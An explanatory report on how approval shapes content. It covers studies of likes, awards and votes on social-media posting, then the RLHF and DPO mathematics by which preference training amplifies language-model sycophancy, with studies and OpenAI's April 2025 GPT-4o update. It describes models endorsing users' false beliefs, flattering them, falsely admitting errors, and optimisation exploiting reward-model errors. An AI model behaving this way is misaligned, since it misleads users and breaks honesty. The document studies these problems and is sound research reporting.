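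In the simulations, posters started with no preference among five positions, two of which were extreme, so 40 per cent of first messages were extreme. After 20 messages, the share had fallen to 29 per cent with likes alone and to 10 per cent with likes and dislikes. Likes alone therefore made posters more moderate in this version of the model, but much less so than likes and dislikes together.

Konovalova and colleagues checked the assumptions separately. The 633 Spanish politicians they studied were more likely to retweet a tweet the closer it was to their own position. Twitter has no dislike button, so they asked 200 people to react to arguments about whether to allow commercial space travel. People tended to like arguments close to their own opinion and to dislike distant ones. In another experiment, 98 people imagined getting various numbers of likes and dislikes on a post. Likes raised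 their stated willingness to post something similar, and dislikes lowered it by nearly as much.

In a test of the main prediction, 600 people chose repeatedly among five options for points, with payoffs taken from the model. People chose the two extreme options 27 per cent of the time when they could only gain points, and 13 per cent when they could also lose them. The result confirms that people learn from such payoffs roughly as the model does. But the options had no political content, so nobody had to give up an opinion to earn points.

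The prediction also depends on how posters interpret dislikes. One version of the model had two opposed groups whose members reacted less to messages from the other side. After 50 rounds, 38 per cent of messages were extreme when only likes were available, compared with 19 per cent when dislikes were available too. With both available, the figure was 54 per cent if posters with extreme views treated dislikes as a sign of success. All these simulations assume that posters care only about feedback, so they are not evidence that people seek approval.

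### Awards at random

In *How Do Peer Awards Motivate Creative Content?*, Burtch, He and colleagues (2022) tested whether approval changes what people write by giving it out at random on the discussion site Reddit. Over two months, they anonymously gave Reddit Gold, an award that users could buy for one another, to posts by 905 people. The recipients then wrote longer posts and posted more often. Their later posts were also more similar to the one that had won the award. *Peer Recognition Increases Content Generation but Reduces Content Novelty* (2019), an earlier summary of the experiment, reports this increase in similarity on three different measures of text similarity. The effects of the award were largest among newer members.

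The awards were given at random, so better writing or a friendlier audience cannot explain the difference. This makes the experiment the best evidence that approval affects content outside a laboratory. There is still some doubt about how it does so, because people who post again sooner may be more likely to still be on the same subject. Part of the similarity would then come from the faster posting.

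*A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study on Reddit, found much less of an effect. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the researchers gave awards worth a dollar to posts and comments by relatively inexperienced users. Half of the awards came from an account that looked human and half from an obvious bot. Each came with a short message that praised the recipient's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said that the post had won a lottery. Including a control group that got no award, the experiment had nine conditions and 2,442 observations.

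Over the next 12 hours, none of the eight kinds of award led people to write more contributions or more words. People praised for logic did not use more analytical language, and people praised for empathy or integrity did not use more emotional or moral language. People who received the lottery award from the bot wrote fewer and shorter contributions than the control group, in a less positive tone. However, Oda and colleagues did not correct for their many comparisons, so the difference in tone (p = 0.037) could easily be due to chance.

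The results on language are especially uncertain because only 545 people, between 50 and 68 in each condition, wrote enough before and after the award for the researchers to analyse. The researchers also did not measure similarity to the awarded post, the measure on which Burtch and colleagues found their effect. Reddit changed its award system between the two experiments, and the later awards came with a message from a stranger, which some recipients may have taken as an invitation to chat. Many people wrote back to thank the human account, but few wrote to the bot.

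Oda and colleagues also suggest that users may have become more cynical about low-effort gestures such as awards and likes. If so, older studies could overstate how much likes affect people now.

### Upvotes, downvotes and luck

Studies of ordinary votes are much larger, but researchers cannot choose who gets the votes. *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan, 2025) compared Reddit users whose posts scored in the top quarter of their community with users whose posts scored in the bottom half. The researchers matched users on factors including their earlier posting, scores, account age and wording, then compared how each group changed from the two weeks before the post to the two weeks after.

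The highly upvoted users' later posts scored an estimated 57 per cent higher than they would otherwise have. These users also posted about 2 per cent more often, and moderators removed their posts about 3 per cent less often. But their later posts were 0.34 per cent less similar to the successful one, a tiny difference in the opposite direction from that in the Gold experiment. Users who had received Gold showed no significant change in similarity. Newcomers moved away from their successful post less than established users did, so the two studies' results are slightly closer for newcomers.

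Regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good or bad luck to be followed by something more ordinary, could account for some of the 57 per cent. That makes the figure weaker evidence than it looks that people learn to write what others like. Lambert and colleagues included only people who had no top-quarter posts in the two weeks before. Some of them were good posters having a bad fortnight, who were more likely than others to do well next.

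An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose half of all users are strong posters, whose posts reach the top quarter 40 per cent of the time, and half are weak posters, whose posts do so 10 per cent of the time. Everyone's first post misses the top quarter, so their records are identical. On the second post, 73 per cent of those who reach the top quarter are strong posters, compared with 31 per cent of those who miss again. On the third post, the first group will reach the top quarter 32 per cent of the time and the second group 19 per cent, although nobody has learned anything. Matching on wording and account age would shrink this gap, but probably not close it.

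In *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior*, Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec found that people whose comments were downvoted went on to write worse comments and to post more often. Simple reinforcement predicts the opposite, because punishment should lead to better comments or fewer of them. The study used 42 million comments from four news sites. It compared pairs of comments whose text was equally good, according to a model that predicted votes from wording alone, but where one had a high share of upvotes and the other a low share. Downvoted users posted about 30 per cent more often than before. Upvoted users posted about 20 per cent more often, with no consistent change in quality, and users who got no votes posted about 15 per cent less.

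Skinner counted attention as a reinforcer. If any vote is a form of attention, that would explain why upvotes and downvotes were both associated with more frequent posting. It would not explain why posting frequency increased more among downvoted users than upvoted ones. Anger might explain that difference, and downvoted users were also more likely to downvote others in the following week.

Regression to the mean is a concern here as well. On CNN's site, the paired comments had an average predicted quality of 0.828, compared with 0.885 for upvoted comments and 0.810 for downvoted ones before pairing. The downvoted comments in the pairs were therefore a little better than the average downvoted comment, and their writers' next comments might have been worse anyway. Cheng and colleagues partly guarded against this by also matching writers on the votes they had received in the past. By the same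 reasoning, the upvoted writers should have improved, but they did not do so consistently. Regression to the mean therefore doesn't fully explain the results, but downvotes may do less harm than they appear to.

### New topics and new audiences

Someone's posts can change because the news has changed or because they have learned from feedback. Adelani, Kobayashi and colleagues (2021) tried to separate these effects in *Estimating Community Feedback Effect on Topic Choice in Social Media*. In their model, the chance that a user's next post stays on the same topic depends on the user's preferences, the topic's general popularity that day, and the feedback the last post received before the next one was posted.

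They concluded that feedback influenced 33 per cent of active Reddit users and 14 per cent of active Twitter users, mostly by making them stay on a topic that had done well. Feedback changed the chance of staying by up to 14 per cent, depending on the person and the amount of feedback. They found no clear effect for most people. Their method assumes that a trend affects everyone equally, so if a golf tournament makes golf fans both post and comment more, the extra posts could be mistaken for learning from feedback. They measured feedback by comments on Reddit and retweets on Twitter, and a comment may be a complaint.

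Adelani and colleagues treated each Reddit community as a topic, so a user who changed topic also changed audience. Das and Lavoie (2014), in *Home Is Where the Up-Votes Are*, found that Reddit users put more effort into communities where they had received more feedback. If Nora leaves a photography forum for a comedy forum, her posts overall will contain more jokes, even if she has only learned where to post and would still post the same way in each forum. Such moves might partly explain why Adelani and colleagues found fewer susceptible users on Twitter, where people usually keep the same followers when they change topic, though the two samples also differed in other ways.

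*Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* (Markowitz and Taylor, 2025) found no consistent evidence that upvotes reinforce hate speech. The study used a list of slurs to identify hate speech in 110 million messages from Parler, a lightly moderated network popular with American conservatives. If likes reinforce what people say, the effect should be easy to find there, because users openly approve of things that other places condemn. When a hateful post got more upvotes than its author's hateful posts usually did, the author's next post was slightly less likely to be hateful. The author's posts over the following week contained slightly more hate, and there was no clear relationship over a month or longer. More upvotes on hateful comments were associated with less hate over three and six months.

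Markowitz and Taylor suggest that people often post again before the upvotes come in. That could explain why hate did not increase in the next post, but not why it decreased. They also cite a study of Gab, a similar network, which found no significant link between the likes on hateful posts and how toxic the same users' later posts were. These results don't rule out learning, since the most hateful users may have formed their habits long before. But they make it hard to argue that likes steadily push people toward whatever their audience rewards.

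### Learning is not yet drift

The random awards and the outrage experiments are reasonable evidence that approval changes what some people post, especially newcomers. The evidence for approval drift is weaker, because these studies hardly measured accuracy or what people would have said without the approval. Upvoted Reddit users broke fewer rules, which may be an improvement. Writers who repeat a successful style after an award have become less original, but they may be writing what they want to. Brady and colleagues note that they measured expressions of outrage and not the emotion, so they cannot tell whether people were exaggerating for their followers or had become angrier.

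To find out, researchers could ask people privately what they think about several issues, vary the likes on their posts at random for a few months, and then ask again. If Nora's posts moved toward the opinions that won likes while her private answers stayed the same, she would be drifting. If her private answers moved too, the likes might have persuaded her, and researchers would need to check her answers against the facts separately to tell whether she had become less accurate.

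## How does training on human preferences favour agreement?

Training on human preferences makes a language model agree with users more often when answers that agree tend to score higher than answers that correct them. A small advantage in score can produce a large change in behaviour. Researchers have to infer from Nora's posts how likes affect her, but developers choose the rule by which people's judgements change a model, so anyone can calculate the rule's effects under given assumptions. Researchers still have to measure whether real raters reward agreement.

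### Turning choices into scores

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method (RLHF) into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Then they collect people's choices between answers and train a reward model to predict those choices. Finally, they train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers use a reward model instead of human raters because the last step needs scores for far more answers than people could read.

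Suppose a rater sees Omar's question about his business plan and two answers to it. One praises the plan and the other points out the gap in the budget. The rater picks one. The reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that turns a question and an answer into a single number, the score r. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects scores with choices:

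P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by 0.5 wins about 62 per cent of the time, and one that leads by 2 wins about 88 per cent. These rates depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change them.

Developers adjust the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For each pair, they minimise a loss, −log P, where P is the probability that the formula gives to the answer the rater chose. If both answers have the same score and the rater picks the praise, the loss is 0.69. Raising the praise's score to 0.5 above the criticism's cuts the loss to 0.47. But a larger lead also makes the choices of raters who pick the criticism less probable. If 38 raters in 100 pick it, the average loss is lowest when the lead is about 0.5.

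A rater's choice records which answer won, but not why. One rater may pick the answer containing praise because it is clearly written and another because it is pleasant to read, and the reward model gets the same data from both.

### Turning scores into a policy

Because the reward model is only an estimate, a language model that developers train hard against it can end up writing answers that score well for the wrong reasons. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and training maximises

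average score − (1/β) × KL(π, π_base).

Here π is the policy in training and π_base is the starting policy. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart the two are. To calculate it, take the logarithm of π(y)/π_base(y) for each answer y, and average over the answers that π produces. The optimisation strength, β, sets how hard training pushes toward high scores, and a larger β means a smaller penalty. (Lambert's textbook uses β for the weight on the penalty, which is the inverse of β here.)

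Suppose a model initially agrees with a user's mistake 30 per cent of the time. Every agreeing answer scores 0.5, every correction scores 0, and β is 2. The table compares four policies the model could end up with.

| Share of agreeing answers | Average score | Penalty | Score minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (no change) | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 54% | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
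| 100% | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.10 |

The best share is about 54 per cent. Beyond that, the penalty grows faster than the score, and by 80 per cent the result is worse than with no training.

A general formula gives the best policy without any trial and error:

π(y) = π_base(y) × e^(βr(y)) / Z.

Training multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight, e^(βr), then divides by the average weight, Z, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. In the example, agreeing answers have a weight of e^(2 × 0.5), or about 2.72, and corrections have a weight of 1. The odds of agreement start at 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying them by 2.72 gives 1.16, so the share of answers that agree rises from 30 to 54 per cent.

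The proof takes two steps. Call the policy in the formula π\*. Substituting its definition into the quantity that training maximises turns that quantity into

(1/β) × [log Z − KL(π, π\*)].

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so no policy can do better than π\*.

A language model has too many possible answers for anyone to apply the formula directly. Reinforcement learning algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) instead approach the optimum gradually, by repeatedly having the model write answers, scoring them, and making the high-scoring ones a little more probable.

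Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims for the same policy without a separate reward model. Solving the formula for the score gives

r(y) = (1/β) × log(π(y)/π_base(y)) + a constant.

The constant is the same for every answer to a given question, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula compares two answers. Developers can therefore use the ratio of new to old probability as the score and train the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. In the example, training multiplied the odds of agreement by e, whose logarithm is 1, and dividing by a β of 2 gives back the original gap of 0.5.

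According to Lambert, reinforcement learning usually performs slightly better than DPO, but many developers use DPO because it is simpler. DPO widens the difference in probability between the chosen and rejected answers, but often does so by making both less probable, with a much larger drop for the rejected one. Some of the lost probability may then go to kinds of answers that appear nowhere in the data.

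Best-of-N selection uses a reward model without changing the language model. The system draws N answers to a question, scores them, and shows the user the highest-scoring one. Only the order of the scores matters. If every agreeing answer scored even slightly higher than every correction, the best of four answers would agree with the user unless all four were corrections. This would raise the share of agreeing answers from 30 to 76 per cent. The two groups' scores usually overlap, so the real effect is smaller.

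### When agreement increases

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use the formula for the best policy to work out when training increases sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's view even when that view is wrong. They consider questions that reveal a false belief. For example, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes". An answer's agreement value, A, is 1 if it endorses the user's belief and 0 if it does not.

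Their first theorem gives the change in the average of A between the starting policy and the best one:

change = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z.

Cov is the covariance across the starting policy's answers. It is positive when agreeing answers tend to have larger weights than corrections. The theorem follows from the formula, because the average of A after training is the starting policy's average of A × e^(βr), divided by Z. Subtracting the original average of A gives the covariance divided by Z. Since Z is always positive, agreement increases exactly when the covariance is positive.

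When A can only be 0 or 1, the theorem becomes

change = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where p is the starting share of agreeing answers, m₁ is their average weight, and m₀ is the average weight of corrections. In the example, this is 0.3 × 0.7 × (2.72 − 1) / 1.52, or 0.24, which takes the share from 30 to 54 per cent. If corrections scored 0.5 higher instead, the same training would cut agreement from 30 to about 14 per cent.

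Suppose instead that the model is confident in the right answer and starts out agreeing only 1 per cent of the time, so p × (1 − p) is about 0.01 instead of 0.21. The odds of agreement still grow by a factor of 2.72, from 1:99 to 2.7:99, but this raises the share only from 1 to 2.7 per cent. Shapira and colleagues conclude that confidence effectively removes the problem.

That is true only while the optimisation is moderate. If β were 10, the same half-point gap would multiply the odds by about 148, and the share would rise from 1 to 60 per cent. A more confident model needs more training before it agrees, but enough training will still make it agree.

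The formula also needs the share of agreement once the prompt includes the user's opinion. A model can give one answer to a plain question with near certainty and still change it when a user objects. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested this with multiple-choice questions on 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured each model's certainty from the probabilities it gave to the options, then added the sentence "I think the answer is X", where X was a wrong option.

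When the sentence came with the question, fine-tuned models switched to the wrong answer on 12 to 52 per cent of the questions they had got right, but seldom on those where they had been most certain. When the same sentence came as a reply to the model's answer, they switched on 61 to 100 per cent, and for most of them certainty did much less to prevent switching. The fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 switched on all of the fifth of answers they had been most certain about. Qwen2.5 Instruct switched on only about a quarter of its most certain fifth, so this weakness is not inevitable. But a developer cannot assume that the starting share is 1 per cent just because a model gets its facts right.

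### Average scores and rare high scores

Under weak optimisation (small β), the weight e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so the change in agreement is roughly β × Cov(A, r). For a single question, agreement rises if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. Shapira and colleagues call the difference between these average scores the mean reward gap. Across many questions, agreement rises if the covariance is positive on average. A few questions with large gaps can outweigh many with small gaps in the opposite direction, particularly if the starting policy agrees about as often as it corrects on those few.

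When optimisation is stronger, the difference in average score between agreeing answers and corrections can wrongly predict which kind will be favoured. Suppose every correction scores 1. Agreeing answers score 0, except for one in a hundred that is unusually charming and scores 5. Agreeing answers average only 0.05, so weak optimisation favours corrections. But the weight given to each answer grows exponentially with its score, so as optimisation gets stronger, the charming answers eventually dominate.

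| Optimisation strength (β) | Share of agreeing answers |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% |
| 0.5 | 22% |
| 1 | 28% |
| 2 | 93% |

At a β of 2, nearly all the agreeing answers are of the charming kind. Shapira and colleagues prove by example that such reversals can happen. In their example, the rare high scores go to corrections, so weak training increases agreement but strong training reduces it. A developer who sees agreement fall after light training therefore can't conclude that heavier training would be safe. Best-of-N has a similar problem, because a larger N makes it more likely that one of the rare answers is drawn.

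### How raters' choices create a gap

Training against a reward model can amplify a preference for agreement in that model's scores. Shapira and colleagues trace this preference to comparisons in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects the user. Comparisons between two agreeing answers, or between two corrections, cannot by themselves make the reward model score one kind of answer higher than the other.

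They first assume that raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and that the reward model has unlimited data. The mean gap then equals the average log-odds with which raters choose the agreeing answer in these mixed pairs. If raters choose it 62 times in 100, the log-odds are log(62/38), or 0.49. A modest bias is therefore enough to produce the half-point gap in the example. Training at a β of 2 turns this bias into a 24-point rise in agreement.

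Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have a lower average score than corrections, because an answer that almost always loses lowers the average more than a narrow winner raises it. Suppose nine agreeing answers in ten beat a correction 60 per cent of the time, and the tenth wins 1 per cent of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54 per cent of all comparisons, but their average score is about 0.09 lower than that of corrections.

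Real reward models do not fit raters' choices exactly, so Shapira and colleagues also prove a weaker result. If all real and predicted chances in mixed pairs lie between 10 and 90 per cent, and the predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average, the gap falls short of the log-odds by at most 0.22. A bias of 62 to 38 would still produce a gap of at least 0.27. If the predictions are off by 5 points on average, the theorem no longer guarantees a gap for this bias.

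A reward model can learn to score agreement highly even if the raters favour neither side of an issue. This can happen when half the users in the data hold one view and half hold the opposite, if raters tend to reward answers that support whatever the user believes.

Shapira and colleagues cite work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. Raters might prefer these answers because support feels kinder, even when the raters don't share the user's belief. A rater may also share the user's mistake and so think the agreeing answer is correct.

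If this second explanation is right, the bias should be strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answers. Omar wrote the business plan and clicked the thumbs-up, so whatever made him miss the gap in the budget also affected his rating. An independent rater would be less likely to miss it for the same reason. Shapira and colleagues conjectured this but did not test it.

### Do reward models score agreement higher?

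Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions from sets such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. In each prompt, the user either added a guess to the question or responded to the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, the researchers had a model generate 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate. They then scored all the answers with three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

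Answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. The proportion was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, but on the rest, training would reward a model for confirming a mistake.

The measurement has weaknesses. The instructions may have changed the style of the answers as well as their content, for example by making the supportive ones more enthusiastic. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have responded to the style, and they did not control for length or tone. The prompts also varied in quality. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and guesses blue, which is not really a false belief.

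In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used a test less open to the objection about style, because they changed what the user said instead of how the model answered. They tested five reward models, four of them close to the best available, and kept only the questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user offered no opinion. When they added a wrong suggestion from the user, the reward models favoured it on 24 to 63 per cent of these questions. The one that led a public ranking of reward models did so on 31 per cent.

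The percentages from the two studies measure different things. Shapira and colleagues compared average scores for many written answers, whereas Fein and colleagues counted how often a user's remark overturned a correct ranking. Both found that a reward model favours a user's mistake on at least a substantial minority of questions. Fein and colleagues did not use these scores to train language models, so their study doesn't show how much such training would change a model's behaviour.

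Shapira and colleagues tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. They divided their prompts by whether agreement or correction had the higher average score, then applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different language model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 with only instruction training. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with users more often on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and less often on the others, as the gap predicted.

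This is a fair test of one step in the argument. A gap measured on staged answers carried over to answers that another model gave without special instructions. But the same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers, so some success was to be expected. The researchers also found that a PPO-trained version of the Llama model was more sycophantic than the version with only instruction training. This fits the theory but doesn't show that the gap was the cause, because PPO training changes many things at once.

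### What the formulas leave out

The theorems about training describe the optimum a model would reach with unlimited flexibility and perfect optimisation. Real training has limited time and computing power, so it can stop well short of that point. It can also exploit errors in the reward model that have nothing to do with agreement. The formulas are therefore better guides to the direction of a change than to its size, and the 54 per cent in the example is not a forecast for any real model.

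The results about raters' choices also use a yes-or-no measure of agreement. An answer to Omar might praise his plan warmly and mention the budget in the last line, or it might avoid judging the plan. Labelling either answer simply as agreement or disagreement loses information. The covariance theorem allows for degrees of agreement, but someone still has to decide how much each answer agrees.

Finally, the theorems treat the reward as fixed, but a company can collect new ratings after each release and train again from the latest model. Even if the gap stayed the same, each round would increase agreement further. Starting from 30 per cent, three rounds at a β of 2 would raise agreement to 54, then 76, then 90 per cent, the same final level as a single round at a β of 6. If users' tastes changed between rounds, the gap would change too, which these formulas do not describe.

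### Agreement without biased raters

A model can also become more sycophantic when the preference data show no bias toward agreement. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, an open model with published training data. They asked it 1,000 factual questions that it answered correctly, then objected to each answer in 11 ways. The model switched to a wrong answer 12 per cent of the time before DPO and 32 per cent of the time after it.

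People had not chosen the answers in this training data. For about half the pairs, the developers took the preferred answer from a large language model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected answer from a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B. For most of the rest, another language model acted as judge. Blank and colleagues found that preferred answers agreed with users about as often as rejected ones (5.9 and 6.4 per cent of the time). When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred just 10.6 per cent of the time. If the model had learned whether to agree from these comparisons, it should if anything have become less sycophantic.

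The explanation seems to lie in the models that wrote the answers. The large model, whose answers were preferred, gave way to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. DPO rewards whatever makes an answer more typical of the preferred writer than of the rejected one, so it apparently reinforced the large model's tendency to give way along with its other habits. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers became the preferred ones, the trained model's rate of giving way fell to 0.6 per cent. Across 15 new versions trained with different pairs of writers, the logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' rates of giving way accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in the results.

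These findings are consistent with the covariance theorem, because DPO has scores of its own, and giving way could score highly even if the data contain almost no examples of it. But they limit the account of where the gap comes from, since a developer could remove every sycophantic answer from the preferred side and still train a sycophantic model.

Some agreement also predates preference training. Yao and colleagues found that models trained only to predict text already deferred to claims in a question, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. These models mostly kept their answers when a user merely objected, while every fine-tuned version gave way more often. In Tülu 3, an open model based on Llama 3.1, the tendency to give way was already present after instruction training, before any preference data was used, and preference training with DPO then reduced it.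 In OLMo 2, the tendency grew at every stage.

Blank and colleagues also found that Tülu 3 became slightly less sycophantic during its original DPO stage. When they repeated that stage with preferred answers from Qwen3-32B and rejected answers from Qwen3-0.6B, its rate of giving in more than doubled.

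## What happened when models were trained on users' approval?

When developers rewarded models for pleasing users, the models pleased them more but gave worse answers in some respects. The clearest evidence comes from one study with real users and one with simulated users. The best-known case, an OpenAI update in April 2025, fits the same explanation, but OpenAI changed several things at once. Experiments with OLMo 3 showed that models can also become sycophantic when nobody has rewarded agreement, so a model's sycophancy alone doesn't show that training on approval caused it.

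### What raters rewarded in 2023

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants released by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants tended to praise a poem or an argument more if the user claimed to have written it. When users questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98 per cent of questions.

To look for a cause, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful of two answers. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model using only these labels predicted 71 per cent of the crowdworkers' choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best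 predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, and the crowdworkers also favoured truthful answers.

Sharma and colleagues then examined the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They collected 266 misconceptions and compared persuasive answers that endorsed them with answers that corrected them. The reward model scored the persuasive answer above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. This comparison favoured the persuasive answers, because each was the best of 4,096 attempts and the corrections gave no explanation. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the persuasive answers, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45 per cent of the time.

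Crowdworkers without internet access also chose the explained corrections less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging responses to other people's misconceptions, so they had no mistake of their own to defend. Some of the reward for sycophancy may therefore come from raters who cannot tell which answer is right, rather than from people who enjoy being agreed with.

The effects were mixed. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user's tastes and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But when the researchers used the reward model from that training to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, the chosen answers repeated that kind of mistake less often. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so that training cannot have been the only cause.

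### Agreement with users who are right

A rater may prefer an answer that agrees with the user because the user is right and the answer is correct. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tried to separate warranted agreement from sycophancy. They had a language model grade how far each answer agreed with the user, on a seven-step scale, and judge whether the user's claim was valid. In a check on 299 examples, this grader matched the majority view of three of the researchers 92 per cent of the time.

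They graded answers from three datasets. The first was HH-RLHF, which Sharma and colleagues had used. The second was Chatbot Arena, where members of the public ask questions and vote between two models' answers. In the third, Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four answers, which the researchers split into pairs.

| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred answer agreed less |
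|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59 per cent of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52 per cent in Community Alignment. The bias in the first two is a little weaker than the 62 to 38 split used as an example in the section on training.

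Much of this bias favoured users who were right. In HH-RLHF, preferred answers were more agreeable than rejected ones by 14.5 percentage points when the user made a valid factual claim, but by only 3.4 points when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. So the preference Sharma and colleagues found is real, but it explains sycophancy less well than it first appeared to.

On the same kind of invalid claim, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment, whose annotators slightly favoured answers that agreed less. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that people are most biased when they rate answers to their own questions. Chatbot Arena's voters do this, so its large margin fits the conjecture. But the datasets also differ in topics, models and instructions, and Chatbot Arena's overall bias was no larger than HH-RLHF's.

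Rewarding warranted agreement could still cause problems if a reward model learns to score agreement highly in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train any models on the three datasets.

Researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the approval of an automated judge. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and gave the judge one set of criteria that emphasised each value and another that suppressed it. After 1,000 training steps, models trained with the emphasising criteria agreed inappropriately on 39.9 per cent of test messages, compared with 36.9 per cent for the others. The emphasising criteria led to more inappropriate agreement for all 20 values. However, the researchers had picked these values because they were likely to make the judge reward sycophancy, and the criteria for social harmony explicitly included rewarding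 the avoidance of contentious corrections. For 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions. The experiment shows that criteria rewarding agreement can make a model agree more, but it doesn't measure how often developers write such criteria by accident.

The largest effect in the study came from showing models a one-paragraph profile of the user, which required no training. The researchers tested 14 models on messages from invented users, with and without the profile placed just before the message. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, and every model showed an increase, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. If Omar's assistant grows more agreeable over several months, its stored notes about him could be the reason, even if nobody has trained it on his thumbs-ups.

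### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025, when around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

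OpenAI published two explanations. The shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training. OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included changes to the use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and so probably amplified the shift.

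An invented example shows how a useful signal could have this effect. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer to Omar 2 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 3 points higher. If the thumbs signal gets a tenth of the total weight, the candid answer leads by 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3, or 1.5 points. If it gets half, the flattering answer leads by 0.5. The flattering answer scores higher at any weight above 0.4, even though both signals still reward the same things.

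OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they mostly worried about its tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

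Users' approval therefore influenced the update twice, first as a reward in training and then as a reason to release the result. The second use could not correct the first, because a model that training has made too eager to please will score better on a test of whether people are pleased.

OpenAI has not published how it weighted its reward signals, what the primary signal measured, how large the difference in the A/B tests was, or how much more often the updated model endorsed mistakes. It also reports no comparison with a version that had every change except the thumbs signal, and it says each change "may have played a part". Training on approval is a plausible explanation from people who could see the data, but outsiders cannot tell whether it accounts for most of the change in the model's behavior or a small part.

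### Hearts as a reward

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report many of the numbers that OpenAI left out. They worked at Meta, whose chatbot lets people hold down on a message and react with a heart, and they used these hearts as a training reward. Of the rewards based on live users' feedback that we know of, the heart is the closest to a like, but people give it to only about one answer in a thousand.

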